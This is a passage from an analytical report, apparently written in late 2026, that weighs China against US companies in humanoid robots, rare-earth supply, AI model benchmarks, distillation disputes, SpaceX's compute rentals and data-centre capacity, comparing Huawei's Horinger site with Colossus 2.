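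Iron is an exception because it runs on Xpeng's Turing chips. A ban on Jetson computers would hurt Xpeng much less than AgiBot or Unitree. Xpeng designs the chips but relies on another company to manufacture them, so it would still be vulnerable to controls on chipmaking.

### Optimus with and without Chinese parts

The best-known estimate of how much Chinese suppliers save robot makers comes from Morgan Stanley. *Humanoid Buy #2*, an investment newsletter (Trader Joe, 2026), quotes the estimate that the parts for a humanoid cost about $46,000 in 2025 with a Chinese supply chain and nearly $130,000 without one, about 2.8 times as much.

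Counterpoint Research puts the cost of making the current Optimus at over $60,000 in the second half of 2026, with the hands accounting for nearly a fifth of the cost of parts. If Morgan Stanley's ratio applies to the whole $60,000, a rough estimate for Optimus is:

cost = $60,000 × (1 + 1.83 × share of Chinese parts replaced)

| Share of Chinese parts replaced, by value | Estimated cost of one Optimus |
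|---|---|
| None | $60,000 |
| A quarter | $87,000 |
| Half | $115,000 |
| All | $170,000 |

The last figure is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. The calculation assumes that everything in the $60,000 is now Chinese, although Tesla designs its own chip and assembles the robot in California. It also assumes that suppliers elsewhere would charge the same for a million sets of parts as for a few hundred. Tesla would presumably first replace the parts whose prices differ least, which would make the figures for a quarter and for a half too high.

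Even with Chinese parts, Optimus costs at least twice the $20,000 to $30,000 price Musk has suggested. That price might become realistic at high volume, but probably not without China. Sun reported in the South China Morning Post in 2025 that analysts already thought a production cost of $20,000 might be out of reach without Chinese suppliers. One of them, Xu Xuecheng of a humanoid research centre in Zhejiang, expected the trade war to put mass production of Optimus on hold, but production did start, though late and slowly.

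Tesla's main suppliers are adding capacity in China and abroad, according to Counterpoint Research, so "Chinese parts" may not be made in China. A gear that a Chinese company makes in another country may escape some tariffs, but the know-how and often the raw materials still come from China.

### Rare-earth magnets

China showed in 2025 that it could use this position. The April controls, which Musk said had affected Optimus, require a separate licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Musk told investors that Tesla could build a car without permanent magnets but had designed them into the robot's arms, where the motors have to be small. He said Beijing wanted assurance that the magnets would not be used in weapons.

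Tesla has never said how many fewer robots it built because of the controls. They may have delayed some robots, but they are unlikely to be the main reason Tesla missed its 2025 target, since later reports mostly attributed the miss to problems with the robot's hand.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year after talks with the United States. Beijing extended the suspension on 9 November 2026, just before it was due to expire, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. It now ends on 10 January 2027.

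The suspension covers only the October rules, which apply to five other rare earths, some processing equipment and some battery materials. Global Rift points out that the April rules are still in force, so Tesla's suppliers still need a licence to export magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium.

If the October rules take effect in January, they will also cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, so buying motors from a third country would no longer be a safe way around the controls. Tesla could switch to magnets without the restricted elements, but its motors would have to be bigger or run cooler. It could also buy from the few refiners outside China. Lynas, an Australian company, began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, but on a small scale.

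### China's industrial robots

China's strength in parts also rests on a much older business, industrial robots. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics' summary of its annual survey, counts 354,000 new industrial robots in China in 2025. That was 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of installations worldwide. The United States came second with almost 38,500, about a ninth as many.

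Even the highest estimate of humanoid shipments for 2025 is about a twentieth of China's installations of industrial robots. Industrial robots use the same kinds of parts as humanoids, including motors, reducers and position sensors, so they give suppliers a steady income while demand for humanoids is small. They also compete with humanoids, because a factory that wants to automate a job can usually buy a robot arm that does it faster.

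Chinese companies made 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%. That was slightly below their 57% share in 2024, which was up from 30% in 2020, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers grew by 15% in 2025 and foreign suppliers by 27%.

Car factories may explain some of this. They installed 38% more robots than in 2024, and foreign makers such as ABB and Fanuc are strongest in the most demanding work. But installations grew even faster in the metal and machinery industry, where Chinese suppliers had 85% of the market in 2024, so Chinese makers must also have lost some market share within industries. One year of data doesn't establish a trend, but Chinese suppliers don't always gain market share, even at home.

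### The precedent of electric cars

Musk has misjudged a Chinese competitor before. In 2011 a television interviewer asked him about BYD, a Chinese battery maker that had moved into cars. He laughed and asked whether she had seen its car. By January 2024 he thought that without trade barriers Chinese carmakers would "pretty much demolish most other companies in the world", according to Barchart (2025). In November 2025 Barchart expected BYD to pass Tesla in sales of electric cars that year, and it did. The companies' own figures, in millions of vehicles, show how quickly the positions changed:

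| Year | Tesla | BYD, battery only | BYD, plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 1.44 |
| 2024 | 1.79 | 1.76 | 2.49 |
| 2025 | 1.64 | 2.26 | 2.29 |

BYD entered 2026 selling about 620,000 more battery cars a year than Tesla, and it also sells hybrids, which Tesla doesn't. Musk misjudged BYD early on because he looked at a crude product and did not expect it to improve so fast. That counts against his forecast that Optimus will be much more capable than any Chinese robot, but it fits well with his view that China is the competitor to worry about.

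MERICS sees the same pattern in robots as in cars, where one leading Western company faced many Chinese ones that had state support, learned to build cheaply and then caught up in technology. Several of the causes apply to robots too. The suppliers are often the same firms, in the same cities. Competition is at least as fierce, with about 150 Chinese companies making humanoids by the government's count. Most of them will probably fail, but the price war should leave the survivors with low costs.

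Tesla may help its rivals again. Its Shanghai factory bought parts from Chinese suppliers, and the volume and experience they gained also benefited local carmakers. If Tesla now pays for production lines that can make 20,000 sets of robot joints a week, the suppliers will want to sell to Xpeng and UBTech as well. Tesla could try to prevent this by contract or by making more of the parts itself, but either would raise its costs.

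Batteries are the clearest cause of China's success in electric cars that doesn't carry over to robots. They are the most expensive part of an electric car, and BYD made its own. A robot's cost is spread over motors, gears, screws and hands, and no Chinese company leads in all of them. Software also matters more in robots, because a humanoid with mediocre AI needs an operator, whereas a car with mediocre driver assistance is still a good car that its owner can drive.

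The biggest difference between electric cars and humanoids is demand. When Musk laughed at BYD, people in China were already buying more than 14 million passenger cars a year. An electric car did the same job as a petrol one, so these buyers could switch once it was cheap enough and had enough range. Makers of humanoids have to create most of their market. Lower prices help only up to a point, because a factory saves nothing by using a slow robot that needs a lot of supervision.

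Sales to laboratories and shows at least give Chinese makers practice in manufacturing while the robots improve. Early sales of electric cars did much the same for their makers. Counterpoint Research notes that Tesla's annual shipments passed 20,000 only in 2013 and 100,000 in 2017. Chinese companies made more than 32,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, a volume between those two points. But many of today's humanoids are still in training, while Tesla's early buyers were already driving their cars to work.

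Musk's 2024 warning also applied only if governments did not put up trade barriers. The United States imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars later that year. BYD still passed Tesla without selling passenger cars to Americans, because demand in China and the rest of the world was large enough. Chinese humanoid makers could do the same, although losing the American market would hurt them more because North America has been their main export market.

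## Kimi and Grok: how close Chinese AI models are

The AI half of Musk's claim is much easier to check than the robotics half, because anyone with a credit card can try the leading AI models, while no outside customer has received an Optimus or an Iron robot. In early December 2026, China's best freely downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. It was about three months behind the best American models overall, though the gap was much wider on some tests and there was no gap on one.

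Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model made Chinese AI famous in early 2025, has a newer but smaller model called V4.1 Flash.

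### Scores on the same tests

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Moonshot's own tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

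Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version that scored the same models on a different set of tests. Kimi's score fell to 46, Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, so Kimi went from 2 points ahead of Astra to 11 behind.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best American score | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | Nine tests combined | 58 (Opus 5.5) | 46 | 32 |
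| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing computer commands | Below Kimi | 67% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks on a computer | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | 34% | 13% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Solve research problems in physics | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | 45% | – |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 expert questions | 68% (Opus 5.5) | 37% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 46% (Opus 5.5) | – | 28% |

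If the index is a simple weighted average, most of Kimi's 12-point gap to Opus 5.5 comes from science and expert knowledge. Terminal-Bench-Science counts for 15% of the index, and Opus 5.5 scored 59% on it, 25 percentage points more than Kimi. That difference accounts for 3.75 points of the gap. HLE-Diamond accounts for another 3.1 and CritPt for 1.6, for a total of about 8.5.

The evidence on programming is mixed. Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but DeepSeek's model had the best score of any open-weight model on FrontierCode, at 28%. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open-weight elsewhere in the same release, so Kimi presumably scored 28% or less. FrontierCode is probably closer to a programmer's job, because it gives no credit for working changes that no maintainer would accept.

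Two things could explain why Kimi did so much worse on the new index. First, tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of it. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on similar ones. Second, some of the new tests are more difficult, and difficult tests reveal differences between models that all did well on easier ones. The scores alone don't show which reason matters more.

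DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is in a lower class than the leading models, so it is fairer to compare it with Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model from the American company Anthropic. Haiku still scored higher, 36 to 32.

### Prices and usage

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Kimi's price is half that of Opus 5.5 and the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on the new index, nine points more than Kimi.

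The price per token also doesn't show what a task costs, because some models use many more tokens than others. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million tokens on the older index, compared with a median of 87 million. Kimi cost $2.11 per task on average. Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, according to 송's *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (2026), which works out to about $5.90.

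On the new index, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol $1.27. If Kimi's cost rose in the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, it would now be about $3.60 per task, nearly three times Sol's. Chinese models have a reputation for being far cheaper than American ones, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software organisation Mozilla found that they are. Kimi is still far cheaper than Anthropic's best models, but probably not far cheaper than OpenAI's lower-priced ones.

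Usage is harder to compare because nobody can count how often companies run a downloaded model on their own machines, and developers that sell access publish different kinds of figures. Demand for Kimi K3 was strong. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling it in July because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). But a company with few chips runs out of capacity sooner, so this doesn't show that Kimi had more users than its American rivals. Franzen also mentions allegations about paid influencers around the October launch, so enthusiasm on social media may be a poor measure of the model's popularity.

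### How to calculate a gap in months

A gap in months is the age of the performance level that the trailing model has reached:

gap = date of comparison − first date on which a leading closed model had the same score or a higher one

Raschka (2026) made this calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 93 days before 3 December, so the gap was about three months.

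The gap depends on the date of comparison. It was 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first pay to use the model, and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. The gap grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so China looks slower just before a release than just after one.

The gap also doesn't measure how long Kimi will need to catch up. By 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368, and nobody knows when a Chinese model will match that. Raschka could compare only publicly available models. American companies may have had models at Kimi's level internally well before September, and Moonshot presumably had K3.1 Pro running before October.

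Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, not how far China trails the United States. The two gaps are about the same when the best open-weight model is Chinese. If a Chinese company had a better model whose weights it kept private, China's gap would be smaller. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is further behind. It scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

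### Why the estimates differ

On 16 October, nearly three weeks before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a gap about twice as large for open-weight models. *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, which includes finding and exploiting software flaws.

Epoch AI calculated this gap using GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because it was then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3 is much weaker overall than Kimi K3.1 Pro, scoring 32 points to Kimi's 46 on the new Intelligence Index. Franzen's article describes Kimi as strong in software security, so the same calculation might give a smaller gap today.

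The size of the gap also depends on which ability is tested. In May, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index. In September, it found a gap of about seven months on a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photos. The British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity for two older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

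Private tests also tend to show larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This supports the suspicion that some of Kimi's good results on the older index came from familiar questions.

An older case shows how much the choice of tests can change the measured gap. By Raschka's calculation, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out on 23 July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier, on 13 May. But on the tests chosen by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

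Raschka's figure of three months is the best single estimate of Kimi's gap because it is recent and covers many abilities. A gap of six months or more is quite possible in cybersecurity, hard science and anything else that differs from the usual public tests.

### What free models change

A model that trails by a few months can still take business from the leaders, because most jobs don't need the best model. Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can offer the model to customers, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Developers of closed models can then charge a large premium only for what the open model can't yet do.

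This helps Moonshot in particular. In July, when it couldn't serve all its customers, it planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days. Krywko points out that other organisations could then run the model on their own machines. American chips that Moonshot can't buy may therefore end up running its models. But customers who get Kimi from another company don't necessarily pay Moonshot, which still has to pay for training its next model.

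Running a downloaded model also gives users some independence. The Decoder, a news site about AI, lists advantages such as keeping data private, adapting the model and not having to worry that its provider will change it or shut it down. The last of these should appeal to companies and governments that don't want to depend on decisions made in San Francisco or Washington.

Kimi's weights are free to download, but running the model still costs money. 송 says Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold. A small company will therefore probably have to rent a server to use Kimi.

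Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive, automated work, while laboratories with closed models could keep an advantage where they can train on feedback from their own users. If that is right, Kimi threatens the American companies' cheaper services more than their expensive ones.

American companies can also build products on Chinese open models. In March 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes AI tools for programmers, acknowledged that it had built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot is one of the strongest Chinese competitors in AI to Musk's SpaceX, which has since bought Cursor for $60 billion.

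GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that it could still turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack.

### Distillation

American companies say Chinese developers have stayed close partly by copying American models through distillation. In this method, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning, because the new model can then learn the steps as well as the result. Companies often distill their own large models into smaller ones, but the leading American developers forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

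OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees.

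Outsiders can't check Anthropic's accusation because the company did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has long argued for tighter export controls on chips. Still, the accusation is specific enough that publishing it would have been risky if it were false.

Even if every figure is correct, distillation explains only part of Moonshot's success. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 7 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, over 2,000 times as many, so most of what the model learned must have come from elsewhere. But a few billion good tokens could make a real difference in the last stages of training, when developers use far less data to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

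DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said it had trained the underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not added such answers on purpose. This is plausible for the early stages of training but doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation. Chinese officials have rejected such American accusations as groundless and as part of an effort to hold back Chinese companies.

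송's article on Moonshot's newest model, K3.1 Pro, lists the dispute among its keywords. But Anthropic made its accusation eight months before that model came out, so the accusation isn't evidence of how Moonshot trained it. Copying alone also can't easily explain how Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Distillation helps a developer stay close behind the leader more than it helps it take the lead, because a developer can't copy a better model until somebody else has built it.

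### Grok's standing in August

Eight days before Musk posted about China, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, which scored 61 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranks it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62, and just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 both cost $0.84 per task, and Kimi K3 was probably Grok's closest match in price and performance.

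Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Musk predicted the next version, Grok 4.7, would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models".

By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Any Grok model that Artificial Analysis tested therefore scored 50 or less. Kimi scored 46, so it was at most four points behind Grok and may have been ahead. Kimi also came first on one of the nine tests, and Grok on none.

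### What Musk said about his American rivals

In July, the month before his post, Musk had pointed to a stronger competitor than China, Anthropic. He wrote that "no company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable", two of Anthropic's models, and predicted that the company would soon have a successor ready, according to the Washington Examiner.

He was just as frank inside his own company. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* describes how, on the day SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. In August, the month of the China post, he briefly renamed a chat group for his AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete".

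That name described SpaceX's business fairly well. Musk had long refused to rent out unused capacity, although xAI's first data centre was using less than half of its computing power. He changed his mind when Anthropic asked in April 2026, according to IT Home's summary of a New York Times report of 23 November. The report also said Musk had told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that renting out its computers paid better than using them all for its own AI.

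Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, which should happen in December. The agreements run to 2029 and could be worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice after early 2027. Google is renting about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX. IT Home reports its payments as $920 million a month, while *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) gives about $800 million. Together the two customers will pay roughly $4 billion a month. SpaceX's whole AI business, by then renamed SpaceXSI, brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter.

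Musk told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". A GPU is a chip used to train and run AI models. Google pays $920 million a month, or about $8,400 per chip. At Grok 4.6's August price of $6 per million tokens of output, a chip would have to produce 1.4 billion tokens a month to earn as much. That is more than 500 tokens a second, ignoring what customers pay for input. A modern chip may be able to produce that many, but it would earn the money only if enough customers used Grok around the clock.

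SpaceX has also cut back its AI projects. It closed an AI companion service in September and moved engineers off a project to build an AI office worker and onto Grok's core model and coding. In November it broke up the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator.

### Rival to the United States or to SpaceXAI

Musk's claim holds up well when applied to countries. The models Artificial Analysis highlighted in its October results all came from four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai). China also has other serious developers, such as Alibaba and Xiaomi, so its position doesn't depend on Moonshot alone. No third country has a comparable group, and "by far" reasonably describes China's lead over the rest.

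China is not clearly catching up with the United States, however. Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's was three in December. The methods differ, but they suggest that the gap is fairly steady, though it is still large in hard science.

The claim is much weaker as a statement about SpaceXAI's competitors. Anthropic was ahead of Grok when Musk wrote the post, and by November he was telling employees that OpenAI was ahead too. Moonshot competes closely with SpaceXAI and may have overtaken it in October, but that makes it one strong rival among several. The claim would be easier to defend as a forecast that Chinese companies would later overtake American ones, but Musk didn't explain it that way in the post.

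Chinese developers could, in one commercial sense, be worse rivals for SpaceX than Anthropic is. Anthropic needs more computing power when it wins customers from Grok, and it rents some of that power from SpaceX, whereas SpaceX usually earns no rent when it loses a customer to Kimi.

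## Horinger and Colossus 2: data centres, chips and electricity

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has more AI computing capacity than any other in the world and supplies part of the computing power that SpaceX rents to Anthropic. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, on its own Ascend chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

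China has far more electricity than the United States but far fewer advanced chips. In 2026 Musk argued first that electricity would decide who leads in AI, and later that chip factories would.

### From chips to capacity

Epoch AI compares data centres in H100 equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and a site's capacity is the number of H100s that could do the same number of calculations per second:

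site capacity = number of chips × performance per chip

Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei's disclosures suggest that each has 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, which makes them equivalent to about 79,800 H100s. Some 8,000 older 910B chips bring the total to about 81,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 Nvidia chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, for a total of 1.112 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger therefore has about 7.3% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The power figure for Horinger comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

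| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | 110,000 Nvidia GB200 and 330,000 GB300 |
| Performance of the main chip (H100 = 1) | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Capacity in H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |

Colossus 2 has almost four times as many chips as Horinger, and each does about three and a half times as much work. It gets two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. To match Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency, Huawei would need about 2,300 megawatts and almost 1.5 million 910C chips. It had sold only 907,000 of those chips to all its customers by the end of March 2026.

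Epoch AI puts the cost of the two sites at $6.4 billion and $35.8 billion. Both figures come to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI probably calculated them from each site's power. They are therefore weak evidence of whether Huawei builds more cheaply than SpaceX.

### What the satellite images show

Epoch AI had to infer most of the figures for Horinger. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on a building limit how much computing it can hold. Satellite images show dense cooling on four buildings, enough for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. A third zone of the campus has similar buildings but much less cooling, so Epoch AI left it out.

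The images also help show which buildings are running. Moving fans leave coloured ghost images in satellite photos, and one photo appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings had shown such signs by August. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in December and raise the site's computing capacity to about 104,000 H100 equivalents.

Images can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI inferred this from its estimates of Huawei's sales. It allowed four months between sale and installation, and assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Each step adds uncertainty. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2.

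The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because SpaceX had to describe the site to investors before going public. Its filing lists two clusters of about 110,000 chips each and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI concluded from the cooling equipment and gas turbines that the expansion was complete by mid-June, so half of the total is still partly inferred.

Horinger is a fair choice for the comparison. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 second, behind a 1,037-megawatt data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

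Construction under way won't narrow the gap much. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028 and Colossus 2 to reach 1.824 million one year earlier. Even if SpaceX then stopped building, Horinger would have less than 8% of Colossus 2's capacity.

### How much electricity each country has

According to official statistics, China used about 10,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly 500 more than in 2024. The United States generated about 4,400, a little over 100 more than the year before. China added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity during the year, ten times as much as the United States.

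Musk has said that China could reach about three times America's electricity output in 2026, but the ratio was closer to 2.4 in 2025. His figure fits generating capacity better, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World puts at 3 to 1 in China's favour. Much of China's new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night, so its lead in capacity is larger than its lead in output. Fortune (2026) overstates solar's role when it calls China primarily reliant on solar power, because coal still supplies more than half of China's electricity.

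AI data centres need little electricity by these standards. Musk estimates that 330,000 GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, including cooling on the hottest day and a reserve for maintenance. By that estimate, Colossus 2 needs about 1.3 gigawatts. At full power all year, it would use around 12 terawatt-hours, or about 0.1% of China's consumption. One year's growth in Chinese electricity use would be enough for about forty such sites, though factories, cars and air conditioners also need that electricity.

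*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says that China's power build-out could help bridge an "electron gap". But electricity can make up for inefficient chips only if there are enough chips. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need only two or three gigawatts, less than 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2025.

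#### Why power is harder to get in Memphis

Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February about SpaceX's difficulties getting electricity (*In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*). A utility can take a year to study a large new connection. A company can build its own gas plant instead, but Musk said turbine makers were sold out through 2030. The scarcest parts are the turbines' blades and vanes, which only three companies in the world cast. He would have preferred solar for Colossus 2, but American tariffs on imported panels are several hundred percent.

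The company therefore put turbines across the state border in Mississippi and ran power lines to Memphis. The civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued in April, alleging that the company was running the turbines without permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency shutdown of the turbines, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

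Musk wrote on 29 November that a new high-voltage link to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, would supply Colossus 2 with almost a gigawatt more power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the utility has not confirmed the amount or a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts.

SpaceX also wants up to 6 gigawatts for a site in Cochise County, Arizona, which Musk has named Colossus 3. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay a vote planned for 9 December.

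Still, SpaceX went from clearing land at Colossus 2 to 946 megawatts in about sixteen months, although the shortage of power cost it money and led to a lawsuit.

### What limits Huawei's chip output

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. According to Epoch AI's longer report, Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

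#### Manufacturing equipment

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error.

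SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

#### Yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, it drops quickly as a chip gets larger:

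yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

Huawei's Ascend 950 has smaller processors than its predecessor, the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working ones from SMIC. Each of the 910C's two processors is about 6.65 square centimetres, while the 950's are about 4. If a factory left an average of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a rate invented for illustration, 26% of the larger processors would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones.

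The trade-off is lower performance in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI uses for its H100 comparison. By that measure, the 950 performs like about half an H100, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. Epoch AI still calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. The 950 does better in 4-bit arithmetic, a less precise kind that is useful for running finished models. Even in 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast.

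#### Memory

Memory is currently the tightest limit. AI processors have to fetch data constantly, so the best chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

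Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind, and the rest will depend on old stock or smuggled parts.

The shortage should ease, but that won't be enough to catch up. Considering only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's lead as:

lead in computing output = lead in usable memory × lead in computing per gigabyte of memory

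That is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, in 2028. China will have much more memory by then, but Nvidia's chips will deliver far more computing power per gigabyte. Even on optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

#### Where Huawei is stronger

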